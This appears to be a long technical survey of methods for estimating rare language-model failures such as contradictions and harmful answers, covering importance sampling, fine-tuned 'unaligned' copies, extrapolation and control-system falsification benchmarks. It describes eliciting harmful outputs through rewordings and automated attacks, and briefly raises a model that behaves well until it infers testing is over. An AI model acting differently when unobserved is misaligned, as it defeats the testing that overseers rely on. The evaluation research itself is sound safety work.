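Two models can have the same overall contradiction rate for different reasons. Model A contradicts itself every time on one question in 10,000 and never on the others. Model B contradicts itself on every question, but only once in 10,000 runs. Asking one ordinary question a million times would produce about 100 contradictions from model B and almost certainly none from model A.

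The splitting estimates from Eshra and colleagues concern rare inputs. The open models they tested always chose the most likely next token, so their answers contained no randomness, but the commercial models kept their default random settings. The driving and humanoid tests included both varying inputs and randomness, but the tester controlled only the track or pose. Several methods from 2026 instead keep one prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's random output to it will be bad.

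#### Weighted ensemble sampling

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that scientists use to simulate rare events in molecules. The model starts many answers to the same prompt. At regular checkpoints, a program sorts the unfinished answers into groups, copies those in small, promising groups and drops some from crowded groups. It then adjusts the answers' weights so that each group keeps its total probability.

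Suppose there are 100 unfinished stories, each with a weight of 0.01, and four of them have taken an ominous turn. The program might continue 50 ominous copies and 50 harmless ones. Each ominous copy then has a weight of 0.04/50 = 0.0008. If three of them end in toxic text and no harmless story does, the estimated rate is 3 × 0.0008 = 0.24%. Because the original model writes every word, the estimate is right on average however the program groups the stories, and poor grouping only makes it noisier.

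The gains so far are small. Liu and colleagues estimated how often a model with 33 million parameters, trained on children's stories, would turn one opening into a toxic story. About a million ordinary samples gave a rate of 1.24 in 100,000, which corresponds to only 13 toxic stories. The best version of reweighted search in their main comparison was about 2.2 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. It grouped stories using the model's internal representations early on and a toxicity score later. A version that used the toxicity score throughout was less than half as efficient as ordinary sampling. Even for the best version, the standard deviation of the estimates between runs was larger than the rate.

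They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests. The estimates were reasonably close to the reference values, such as 2.2% against 2.6% for one request about disinformation, but ordinary sampling can easily measure rates that high. The method showed a more distinctive advantage when the group widened its definition of a toxic story after the test. The same weighted samples gave estimates within about 14% of the new reference rate, while two methods that had steered the model toward the original definition were about 60% off. Developers often discover new kinds of failure after a test, so being able to reuse old samples could be valuable.

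#### Iterative unalignment

Yang and colleagues get far larger savings by training a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. They draw answers from the copy and weight each answer y by p(y)/q(y), where p(y) is its probability under the original model and q(y) is its probability under the copy. Both can be computed because each model assigns a probability to every token.

The training has to make the event common without teaching the copy only one way to produce it. At each step, it increases

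S − λR,

where S is a signal that rises as the event becomes more likely, R measures how far the copy has moved from the original, and λ sets the balance. If the observed weights become too uneven, the program raises λ to hold the copy closer to the original.

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token in a short text, because the group could calculate the true probabilities of such events, down to about one in a billion. For 50-token texts from GPT-2 and events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten in 95% of attempts. Ordinary sampling would have needed about 92 million. Training each copy used another 38,400 samples, but even with that training included,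 the method took about 1/950 of the computing time of ordinary sampling.

Training is not worth the compute for more common events. When the event was that "the", "was" and "people" all appeared within ten tokens, which happens about once in 2,000 texts, the whole procedure took 11 times as much compute as ordinary sampling. For a similar event with a probability of about one in 270,000, it took about an eleventh as much.

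Long answers could be harder to handle, because the weight of an answer is a product over all its tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% in the same direction at each of 1,000 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000. The longest texts in the tests had 50 tokens, far fewer than a reasoning model may write before it answers. The training signal was also unusually good, since the group knew exactly which words it wanted.

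*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a related method that steers a model's activations toward harmful answers instead of retraining it. Yang and colleagues report that it reduced the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 20 for harmful outputs with probabilities of about one in 10,000. The method needs examples of the harmful behaviour first.

#### Rare event analysis

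Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrowed their method from statistical physics. Their program takes a finished story, cuts it at some point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version so that, over many steps, stories appear with probability proportional to

p(y) · exp(−λφ(y)),

where φ(y) is the score of interest. With λ = −1, a story that scores one point higher becomes 2.7 times as common relative to the original model. The group ran chains of such edits with many values of λ, then combined the results with weights that undo the preference.

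One experiment estimated how often an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories would continue a particular opening with text that is very hard to read. Using about 400 million tokens per method, the edited chains measured probabilities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could. The chains also found a failure that few people would have thought to look for. Some of the hardest-to-read texts repeated a syllable dozens of times, and the model gave this nonsense a high probability.

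For the rarest texts, only the order of magnitude of the estimates is likely to be right, because some estimates changed by nearly their whole value when Dorman and colleagues doubled the number of steps. The method also needs a score that rises gradually toward the event. Yang and colleagues tried the method on their token events with 1.38 times the computing budget of one of their own small estimates, and it never produced an event rarer than about one in 100,000. Yang and colleagues developed a competing method, but their result fits Dorman and colleagues' own advice to construct a smooth substitute score when the property of interest is usually absent.

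### Estimating the rate of contradictions

Adapting the input-based methods to contradictions takes little work. The tester draws an event from ordinary questions, code generates its negation, and the model answers a question about each. The weight depends only on how the tester chose the event, because the event determines the negation. Users seldom ask both questions, so the resulting rate is the share of their questions on which the model would contradict itself if someone also asked about the negation.

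Rare outputs are more complicated, because a contradiction depends on two random answers. If the model gives them in separate conversations, the answers are independent, and the pair's weight is the product of the two answers' weights. Independence also offers a shortcut. Suppose a model usually gives a bill a 70% chance of passing and a 30% chance of failing. Once in 100 runs it gives 80% for passing, and once in 100 runs it gives 40% for failing. The two forecasts add up to 120% only when both unusual answers occur, which happens in one of every 10,000 pairs of runs.

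A test of 1,000 separate pairs would probably contain no such contradiction. But the tester can compare each of the 1,000 "pass" answers with each of the 1,000 "fail" answers, which makes a million pairs. About ten unusual answers on each side will produce about 100 contradictions, or one in 10,000 pairs. Many of these pairs share an answer, so the standard error is still about 45% of the rate, but the comparison needs no extra calls to the model.

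If the unusual answers are extremely rare, the tester could apply weighted ensemble sampling or the edited chains to each question separately, using the forecast as the score, and then compare the two weighted sets of answers. But a model may state its forecast only after long reasoning, so the program would need an earlier signal, such as a provisional forecast from a side copy of the conversation.

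The probabilities a model gives to an event and its negation should add up to 1, and iterative unalignment would need one training signal for totals above 1 and another for totals below 1. Training the copy to give higher probabilities to both the event and its negation would find totals above 1, but it would make totals below 1 rarer and leave those contradictions out of the estimate. The tester could train one copy for each direction and add the two rates.

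If both questions appear in the same conversation, the tester can treat the whole transcript as one output and use any of these methods. But this doesn't measure contradictions between separate conversations, because the model's earlier answer can influence its later one. In Andrews and Sarkar's test, asking about linked events together made the answers far more consistent.

The tester also has to turn a failure rate for one prompt into a rate over many. Iterative unalignment uses 38,400 training samples for each copy of the model, so applying it to 1,000 questions would take more than 38 million samples before the tester drew any answers for the estimate. Searching for rare inputs seems a better place to start. Chance explained only a small part of the paraphrase violations that Fluri and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo. If newer models behave similarly, most of their contradictions will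 come from particular questions, and a weighted search over questions will measure more of the failure rate than repeated runs of a few prompts.

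## The case for extrapolating from near-failures

When a test produces no failures, a random sample gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, and importance sampling gives an estimate of zero. Extrapolation can still give a nonzero estimate, because it uses how close ordinary inputs came to failing.

Suppose a tester checks the negation rule on 1,000 questions. For each question, the tester adds the model's probabilities for a statement and its negation, measures the gap between the total and 1, and counts a gap above 0.2 as a failure. No question fails, but ten have gaps above 0.08, and one of those has a gap above 0.14. Gaps above 0.14 are therefore a tenth as common as gaps above 0.08. If the rate keeps falling tenfold with each additional 0.06, gaps above 0.2 occur on one question in 10,000, or 0.01%. The rule of three ignores the sizes of the gaps, so it gives only an upper bound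 of 0.3%. Hydrologists use similar reasoning to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of river records.

### Rare outputs from small transformers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared extrapolation with importance sampling on a problem small enough to find the right answers. The study used three transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with one, two and four layers. It generated random inputs from eight distributions, such as English words, Spanish text or pieces of Python code, drawing each token in an input independently. The rare event was that the model ranked one particular token as the most likely to come next.

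To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per model and distribution, each with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could make about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, so a random sample of that size would usually contain no example of the target.

Both importance sampling methods favour inputs that raise the target's *logit*, the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) multiplies the usual probability of each input token by exp(s/T), where s is the average gradient of the target's logit with respect to that token and T sets the strength of the preference. If a token raises the logit by 2 and T is 1, ITGIS favours that token by a factor of e², or about 7.4. ITGIS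 treats each token independently, so it can't represent combinations, such as a target that appears only when the last two tokens match.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) weights whole inputs by exp(M/T), where M is the target's logit for the complete input. It finds inputs by a random walk that replaces one token at a time and uses gradients to propose replacements, an idea taken from the GCG attack.

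The extrapolation methods run the model only on ordinary inputs. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) measures the gap between the highest logit and the target's logit on each input, then fits a normal distribution to these gaps. If the gap averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, it must fall five standard deviations below its mean for the target to have the highest logit, which has a probability of about one in 3.5 million. Wu and Hilton used a slightly adjusted version of this formula.

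For each input, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) takes the list of 512 activations from which the model computes its logits and splits it into a part a, which lies along one chosen direction, and a remainder b. It then combines the a from one input with the b from another and counts how many of these mixtures would produce the target. 65,536 inputs give about 4.3 billion mixtures, as many as there were samples used to estimate the true probabilities, and sorting makes it possible to count the successes without checking each mixture.

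This resembles comparing every "pass" answer with every "fail" answer from separate conversations. Separate conversations are independent, but QLD has to assume that a and b are, because they are chosen only to be uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. For example, a number drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though it completely determines the square.

QLD also gains nothing if only one part matters. If the target appears whenever a exceeds 10, mixing can't help, because it never creates a larger a than the sample already contained. But if the target appears when a + b exceeds some limit and both parts contribute equally, mixing can combine a high a from one input with a high b from another. Finding an event with a probability of one in 100 million then takes roughly 10,000 inputs instead of 100 million.

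Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the *Itakura–Saito loss*,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, so the researchers first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. The table gives the average losses, where lower is better.

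| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD (extrapolation) | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD (extrapolation) | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS (importance sampling) | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS (importance sampling) | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best at every size, and the normal distribution did only slightly better than a constant guess. QLD improved when given many more inputs, but it leveled off while still worse than importance sampling, so the independence assumption was limiting its performance.

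Wu and Hilton nevertheless want better extrapolation methods, because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the event. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any text into a 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen number, but anyone who knows what the model is doing can treat its output as random and estimate the probability of that number as one in 2²⁵⁶. A more worrying case is a model that behaves well until it sees evidence that testing is over. Extrapolation might also give developers a new way to make failures rarer, by training a model to lower its estimated failure rate without having any failures to train on.

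The SHA-256 example is an argument for understanding how a network computes its answers, beyond fitting a curve to its outputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) pursues this for simple networks with random weights. Its method approximates the distribution of the activations, including their mean, variance and skew, without running any samples. For events expected less than once in the whole sample, it beat every sampling method the study tried. Extrapolating from the sample's mean, variance and skew came next, followed by fitting a normal distribution. Counting events in the sample came last, behind always answering zero. The comparison did not include importance sampling, and trained networks have structure that random ones lack.

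### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu ran the same benchmark with a new method that applies multilevel splitting to activations. It starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs and scores each by how far the target's logit is above or below the highest competing logit. Each round keeps the top 40%, so it takes about 23 rounds to reach a one-in-a-billion event. This search gets stuck less often than a search over text because activations can change by any small amount, while text changes a whole token at a time.

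The program needs a formula for how common different activations are, but the true distribution is unknown. Parulekar and Liu used Student's t-distribution, which makes extreme values more likely than a normal distribution does. In a test on 12 targets with hexadecimal inputs, 92% of estimates were at least 1,000 times too low with a normal distribution, compared with 8% with the t-distribution. The search may also reach activations that no text can produce.

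Parulekar and Liu objected to the way Wu and Hilton had adjusted the estimates before scoring them, because a real tester wouldn't know any true probabilities. They left the estimates alone and used a loss that remains finite at zero,

L = ∫ₚ^q (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt,

where p is the true probability, q is the estimate and ε is a tiny constant. They also rescaled it so that the same relative error costs about the same for common and rare events. When α is 1.5, estimates ten times too low and ten times too high both cost about 3. When α is 2, the loss is nearly the same as Wu and Hilton's, so underestimates cost much more.

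The best method depended on this penalty. With α at 1.5, splitting had average losses of 17, 51 and 28 on the one-, two- and four-layer models, compared with 67, 54 and 47 for QLD. With α at 2, splitting had losses of 670, about 20,500 and 4,547, compared with 8, 2,017 and 857 for QLD. QLD tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Splitting was closer to the truth on average but sometimes severely underestimated. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer QLD's errors, even though they are larger under equal penalties.

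Both methods beat importance sampling by a wide margin under either penalty, the reverse of Wu and Hilton's result. One reason is that Parulekar and Liu left importance sampling's frequent zeros unadjusted. They also fixed an error in the public code for QLD. The size of the margin depends on ε, which determines how heavily a zero is penalized, but the reversal still weakens the earlier evidence for importance sampling.

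The rarest "true" probabilities are uncertain because a sample of 4.3 billion inputs contains only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event, which gives a standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least certain targets, splitting no longer beat QLD consistently under equal penalties. Splitting is also slow, taking about 400 seconds per target on the two-layer model, compared with 1.3 seconds for QLD.

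### Forecasting from the highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied extrapolation to much larger models, using output probabilities instead of activations. They start from each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a randomly generated answer shows a particular behaviour. This can be above zero even if the model refuses the query almost every time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When it generated 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

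Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A probability of one in a million becomes a score of −2.63, 50% becomes 0.37, and 99% becomes 4.60. A score can be any real number, so any score the method forecasts converts back into a valid probability.

The forecast relies on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest values in large samples. For many kinds of data, these maxima approximately follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which each further step up the scale makes high scores rarer by the same factor. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

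ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. Its share is 1/n, so

−ln n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues print this formula with −b in place of +b, apparently by mistake. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives it with the plus sign.

The negation example shows the difference, using the gap itself as the score. One question in 100 has a gap above 0.08 and one in 1,000 has a gap above 0.14, so a is −38.4 and b is −1.54. Among a million questions, the largest gap should be around (13.82 − 1.54)/38.4 = 0.32. The printed formula would give 0.40. It would also put the largest gap among 1,000 questions at 0.22, although the tester measured 0.14.

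The method fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test. It assumes that a share 1/(m + 1) of queries exceed the highest of m scores, 2/(m + 1) exceed the next highest, and so on. Ten scores determine the slope only roughly. If gaps become ten times rarer with every increase of 0.042 instead of 0.06, the rate above 0.2 is about one in 27,000; if the increase is 0.078, it is about one in 5,900.

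Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most tests, the behaviour was one specific harmful answer, because they could calculate its probability without sampling. Using 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base models. They compared the line with a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

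The line's forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 (2.4 orders of magnitude) for the normal distribution. The line underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that share and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Forecasts were better with larger tests, and 86% were within a factor of ten when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000.

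The method did better at forecasting the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold such as 50%, which is closer to a failure rate. The behaviour in this case was giving a revealing keyword. The line's forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average (0.76 to 0.84 orders of magnitude), even though the true shares were so small that the test was unlikely to include an example. Forecasts from the normal distribution were off by a factor of at least 2,000 (3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude). A factor of six or seven is still a large error for a developer whose acceptable limit is close to the forecast.

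A deployment can also be risky even if no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

The forecasts could also help plan a directed search. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap model that could write many queries and an expensive one that could write fewer but better ones. The forecasts picked the more productive model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

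For contradictions, the elicitation probability would be the chance that a model's separate answers to a question and its negation conflict by more than 0.2. The tester could estimate it by sampling both answers many times. For testers who have the weights, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* gives a way to estimate small elicitation probabilities with less computation. In that study, estimates from 30% of a set of reworded harmful requests predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large and contained other rewordings of the same requests.

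### A test on chess contradictions

Fluri and colleagues published results for the chess engine Leela that can be used to try extrapolation on real violation scores. The calculation below forecasts how many positions have gaps above 0.5, using only the shares with gaps above 0.05 and above 0.1. A few thousand positions would be enough to estimate those two shares roughly.

| Rule | Forecast if each extra 0.05 makes gaps rarer by the same factor | Forecast if each doubling does | Measured rate |
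|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended moves | 1 in 400 million | 1 in 4,100 | 1 in 3,300 |
| Board transformations | 1 in 240,000 | 1 in 260 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Forced moves | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A straight line through the gaps themselves fails badly for all three rules, because large gaps are much more common than it implies. Using the logarithm of the gap, so that each doubling has the same effect, works very well for recommended moves. For the other two rules, the forecast rate is about four times too high in one case and about 15 times too low in the other. A tester who saw only the small gaps would have had little reason to prefer either scale, but the choice changes the forecast for recommended moves by a factor of about 100,000.

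A tester can partly guard against this by first forecasting something they can check against the sample. If the shares above 0.05 and 0.1 give a poor forecast of the share above 0.25, the tester should not trust the same scale at 0.5.

### Failures that give no warning

Extrapolation assumes that rare failures are more extreme versions of common near-failures. Suppose the forecaster in the negation example also has a separate fault. Because of an error in its training data, it answers 90% to both a question and its negation whenever the question names a particular stock exchange. One question in 5,000 names that exchange, and each of these produces a gap of 0.8.

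A test of 1,000 questions has an 82% chance of containing none of the questions that trigger the fault. The ten highest gaps are then the same as they would be without the fault, and extrapolating the line fitted to them gives a rate of one in a billion for gaps above 0.5. The true rate is at least one in 5,000, or 200,000 times as high. Checking how well the line fits would not reveal the problem, because the line fits the questions in the test well.

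Schwarzer and Niekum analysed this weakness in Jones and colleagues' method. They found that when the line is fitted to ten scores, chance variation in the highest scores usually makes the forecast too high. A curved tail can make it too high or too low. When the test misses a rare kind of dangerous input, the forecast is too low. No forecasting method that uses only common inputs can correct this error if their scores reveal little about the rare ones.

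They also tested the method on toxic prompts from WildChat by forecasting the highest probability that any prompt would get a reply beginning with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 others was about 60 times too low.

Jones and colleagues had found underestimates only about a third of the time. The results probably differ because a language model wrote all their queries for a given substance from the same instructions. Real users write many different kinds of prompt, so a small sample is more likely to miss a dangerous kind. Schwarzer and Niekum also proved that two input distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment.

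Even rewording a request can remove the warning. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia. With the worst of 25 rewordings, the chance was 19%, although nobody had written them as attacks. A test with only the original wording would have recorded a very low score.

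Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to fail in ways that are easier to forecast. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts came from an automated attack. A test of 44 prompts would contain no attack 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts would contain at least one 94% of the time. This training reduced the squared forecast error for new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks much less likely.

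The training needs a safeguard, because making a model worse can also make it more predictable. In a version without one, the forecasts improved, but the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. The method also needs large training sets that include the rare kinds of input, so it offers little protection against kinds nobody has thought of.

A directed search can help find such kinds. If it finds the stock-exchange fault, the tester can measure how often users mention that exchange, test those questions separately, and extrapolate only within the remaining questions. In the example, the fault adds two failures per 10,000 questions to the one extrapolated from the line, for a total of three.

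## Which method finds more violations for the same budget

Directed search usually finds rare failures with fewer tests than random sampling, but its advantage depends on how rare the failures are and how well the score guides the search toward them. The fullest comparisons come from control systems, because engineers have run search tools on the same simulators since 2017 in a competition called ARCH-COMP. Random sampling did as well as any tool on some of the competition's requirements, but found no violations of others in 15,000 simulations.

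### Two measures that can disagree

Most search methods involve chance, so researchers run each one several times and report two numbers. The *falsification rate* is the share of runs that find a failure within the budget. The *mean simulations to failure* is the average number of simulations in those runs. The mean leaves out the unsuccessful runs, so it can make a poor method look efficient.

Peltomäki and Porres (2025), in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, compared random sampling with OGAN, their own black-box method. OGAN trains one neural network to predict an input's score and another to propose inputs with low predicted scores. Each method had 50 runs of up to 300 simulations. One requirement for a car with an automatic gearbox was that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below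 50 for the first eight seconds.

| Method | Falsification rate | Mean simulations in successful runs | All simulations per failure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 16% | 123.6 | about 1,700 |
| OGAN | 100% | 132.4 | 132 |

Random sampling has the lower mean, although 42 of its 50 runs found no failures. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the total number of simulations across all 50 runs divided by the number of failures found. By that measure, OGAN was about 13 times as efficient as random sampling.

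Peltomäki and Porres recommend plotting a *survival curve*, which shows the share of runs that have not yet found a failure after each number of simulations. A run that finds no failure within the budget of 300 simulations is recorded as needing more than 300, just as a medical trial records a patient who is alive at the end as surviving longer than the trial. The curve falls faster for a better method, and its height at the end of the budget is one minus the falsification rate.

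### What a fair comparison needs

OGAN also spends time training its networks, which took up about 60% of its running time on the same gearbox requirement. The average run took 236 seconds with OGAN and 134.5 seconds with random sampling. Random sampling needed about 840 seconds for each failure it found, so OGAN's advantage was less than fourfold in time, compared with 13-fold in simulations. Training time matters less when each test is slow, as it would be with a language model that reasons for a minute before answering.

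Human effort is harder to count. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) explain in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* that, for the 2025 competition, the developers of a tool called ATheNA reverse-engineered the simulated system and then wrote a special scoring rule for every requirement. The team behind another tool, FlexiFal, chose the size of its starting dataset by trial and error. The simulation budgets also differed. A tool called Ψ-TaLiRo was at a disadvantage because its optimizer had to share 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a system, while other tools could use 1,500 on each.

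Every method must also choose from the same inputs. The competition has a free format, in which teams decide how the inputs may vary over time, and a fixed format, in which inputs change in steps at set times. One requirement is that a car must stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after changing into it. Random sampling found a violation in one of ten runs in the free format, after 923 simulations, and in all ten runs in the fixed format, after an average of 20.5 simulations. Changing the format made a bigger difference than most changes of search method.

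Results from ten runs are uncertain. With random sampling, the number of tests before the first failure has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so the mean of ten successful runs has a standard error of roughly a third of its value. Falsification rates are also uncertain. OGAN made a simulated F-16 hit the ground in seven of ten runs, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 93% for its success rate.

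Many failures may come from a single fault. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2024) groups two failing inputs together if every segment of one lies within 5% of the matching segment of the other. On one gearbox requirement, the paper's method, WOGAN, scored 107.5 times as high as random sampling for finding different failures. But this grouping merges few failures when inputs have many parts. With three numbers per input, a new random test has about a 19% chance of resembling one of 1,500 earlier tests. With 12 numbers, the chance is practically zero, so almost every failure counts as new even if all of them have the same cause. For contradictions, a more useful measure would be the number of separate repairs a developer would have to make.

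### Random sampling in the ARCH-COMP competition

The 2025 benchmarks included the gearbox, a fuel controller, a levitating magnet, five cars following one another, an F-16, a steam condenser, a pacemaker and five synthetic systems. Each tool had ten runs per requirement, of up to 1,500 simulations each. Teams ran their own tools, and the organisers checked most of the reported failures by simulating the inputs again.

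The table shows seven requirements in the fixed format, where every method could choose from the same inputs. Each cell gives the number of successful runs out of ten, followed by the mean number of simulations in those runs. The last column comes from the 2026 competition, described in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026). The other results are from 2025.

| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ForeSee | Ψ-TaLiRo | FReaK | GLLMPro |
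|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 5 (406.2) | 5 (1,131.7) | 10 (4.5) | 10 (1) |
| Engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 seconds | 10 (18.8) | 10 (15.7) | 7 (135.6) | 10 (13.7) | 10 (2.2) | 10 (1) |
| Stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds | 10 (20.5) | 10 (6.9) | 10 (15.0) | 10 (10.1) | 10 (17.7) | 10 (36.4) |
| Stay in third gear for 2.5 seconds | 10 (1.5) | 10 (2.1) | 10 (2.3) | 10 (4.1) | 10 (3.9) | 10 (1.7) |
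| Stay in fourth gear for 2.5 seconds | 10 (47.9) | 10 (34.3) | 10 (60.7) | 10 (37.4) | 10 (103.0) | 10 (161) |
| Speed below 50 for 8 seconds if engine below 3,000 rpm | 10 (472.2) | 6 (504.5) | 10 (171.5) | 6 (782.2) | 10 (17.4) | 9 (316.7) |
| A rule about the gaps between five cars | 10 (37.4) | 10 (16.7) | 10 (68.6) | 10 (32.2) | 10 (47.5) | 7 (250.9) |

FReaK was the strongest tool in 2025. Like Kötz and colleagues' method, it uses a learned model of the system to choose inputs for the real simulator. In one later ranking, it was the best competition tool on 20 of the 21 requirements in the free format. On the remaining one, the rule about gaps between cars, random sampling needed the fewest simulations on average, 28.5 against 31.4 for ARIsTEO, but with ten runs each that difference is too small to rank one above the other.

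In the fixed format, FReaK took more than twice as many simulations as random sampling to break the fourth-gear rule. The organisers named no winner in either year. A few means in the 2025 results exceed the supposed limit of 1,500, and one is 7,000, so some of the figures should be treated with caution.

### A language model as the search algorithm

GLLMPro, which entered in 2026, uses a language model, an August 2025 version of GPT-5, to choose the tests. It gives the model the requirement, the names of the inputs and the scores of earlier tests, and asks for up to eight new inputs at a time. In all ten runs, the first input made the car exceed 120 within 20 seconds. Random sampling never found an input that did this.

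The task is easy for anyone who knows what a throttle does. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) shows that holding full throttle throughout takes the car to 120.2 within the 20 seconds, while easing off partway leaves it at 119.6. A random drive hardly ever keeps the throttle that high. If a failure required the throttle to be in its top 5% in each of four five-second segments, random sampling would produce one such drive in 160,000, even ignoring the brake.

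GLLMPro did worse than random sampling on several other requirements, including the rules about fourth gear and the gaps between cars. On the rule about keeping speed below 50, its successful runs needed fewer simulations on average, but one run found no violation. Including that run's 1,500 simulations, GLLMPro used about 483 simulations per violation found, almost the same as random sampling's 472. On a similar rule with a speed limit of 65 over 20 seconds, GLLMPro's successful runs averaged 239.1 simulations against random sampling's 326.8, but two runs found no violation. Including those runs, GLLMPro used about 614 simulations per violation found, nearly twice as many as random sampling.

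Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built a similar tool with a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, and told the model when each simulation had come closest to failure. They limited the tool to 100 simulations per run and used the free format. It ranked first on 14 of 21 requirements against the 2025 competition tools, including two ties. For six requirements, it found a failure on the first simulation in every run. But for the levitating magnet's requirement, it found a failure in only one of ten runs, while random sampling found one in all ten, after a mean of 38.6 simulations. The lower limit doesn't explain this, because random sampling at that rate would succeed within 100 simulations about 93% of the time.

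These results may overstate how well a language model would find contradictions. GPT-5 could use the common knowledge that more throttle makes a car go faster, and its training data may have included the gearbox benchmark, which has been public for about a decade. Nobody has comparable knowledge of which words make a forecaster contradict itself, so a language model would have to learn this mainly from the scores. GPT-5 did worse on the requirements where it had to learn that way, though newer models may learn faster.

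### When random sampling wins

Random sampling needs 1/p tests on average to find a failure that occurs with probability p. A directed search first uses c tests to learn where to look, then finds failures with a higher probability q, so it needs roughly c + 1/q tests. If it takes 75 tests to learn and then succeeds once in ten, it needs about 85. That is far fewer than random sampling needs if failures occur once in 1,000 tests, but more than it needs if they occur once in 20.

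OGAN starts with 75 random tests, so it cannot beat random sampling on failures that usually turn up within those 75, which explains several of the ties. Peltomäki and Porres excluded nine competition requirements because random sampling found violations of them too easily, so their comparison favours OGAN more than one using the full set would.

The same reasoning applies to language models. In Potash's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol had large gaps on two of 130 probability checks, so a random sample of similar checks should turn up about one large gap in every 65. A directed search might still be collecting its first data after 65 checks. It could help much more with rarer failures, such as Leela's large mirroring errors in chess, which occur in about one in 10,000 positions.

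Random sampling can also win because the score misleads the search. For the rule about keeping below 50 with the engine under 3,000 rpm, the score is

max(peak engine speed − 3,000, 50 − peak car speed).

A failure requires a fast car and a slow engine, so both terms must be negative. The engine-speed term can be as high as 1,800 and the car-speed term is never above 50, so engine speed dominates the score at first. The search lowers the score by reducing the throttle, but this also slows the car and makes a failure less likely. On a version of this rule with a limit of 35 over four seconds, random sampling took 156.6 simulations on average in the 2025 fixed format. ARIsTEO, ATheNA and Ψ-TaLiRo took between 177 and 305. ForeSee, which is designed to stop one quantity from hiding another, took 56.8.

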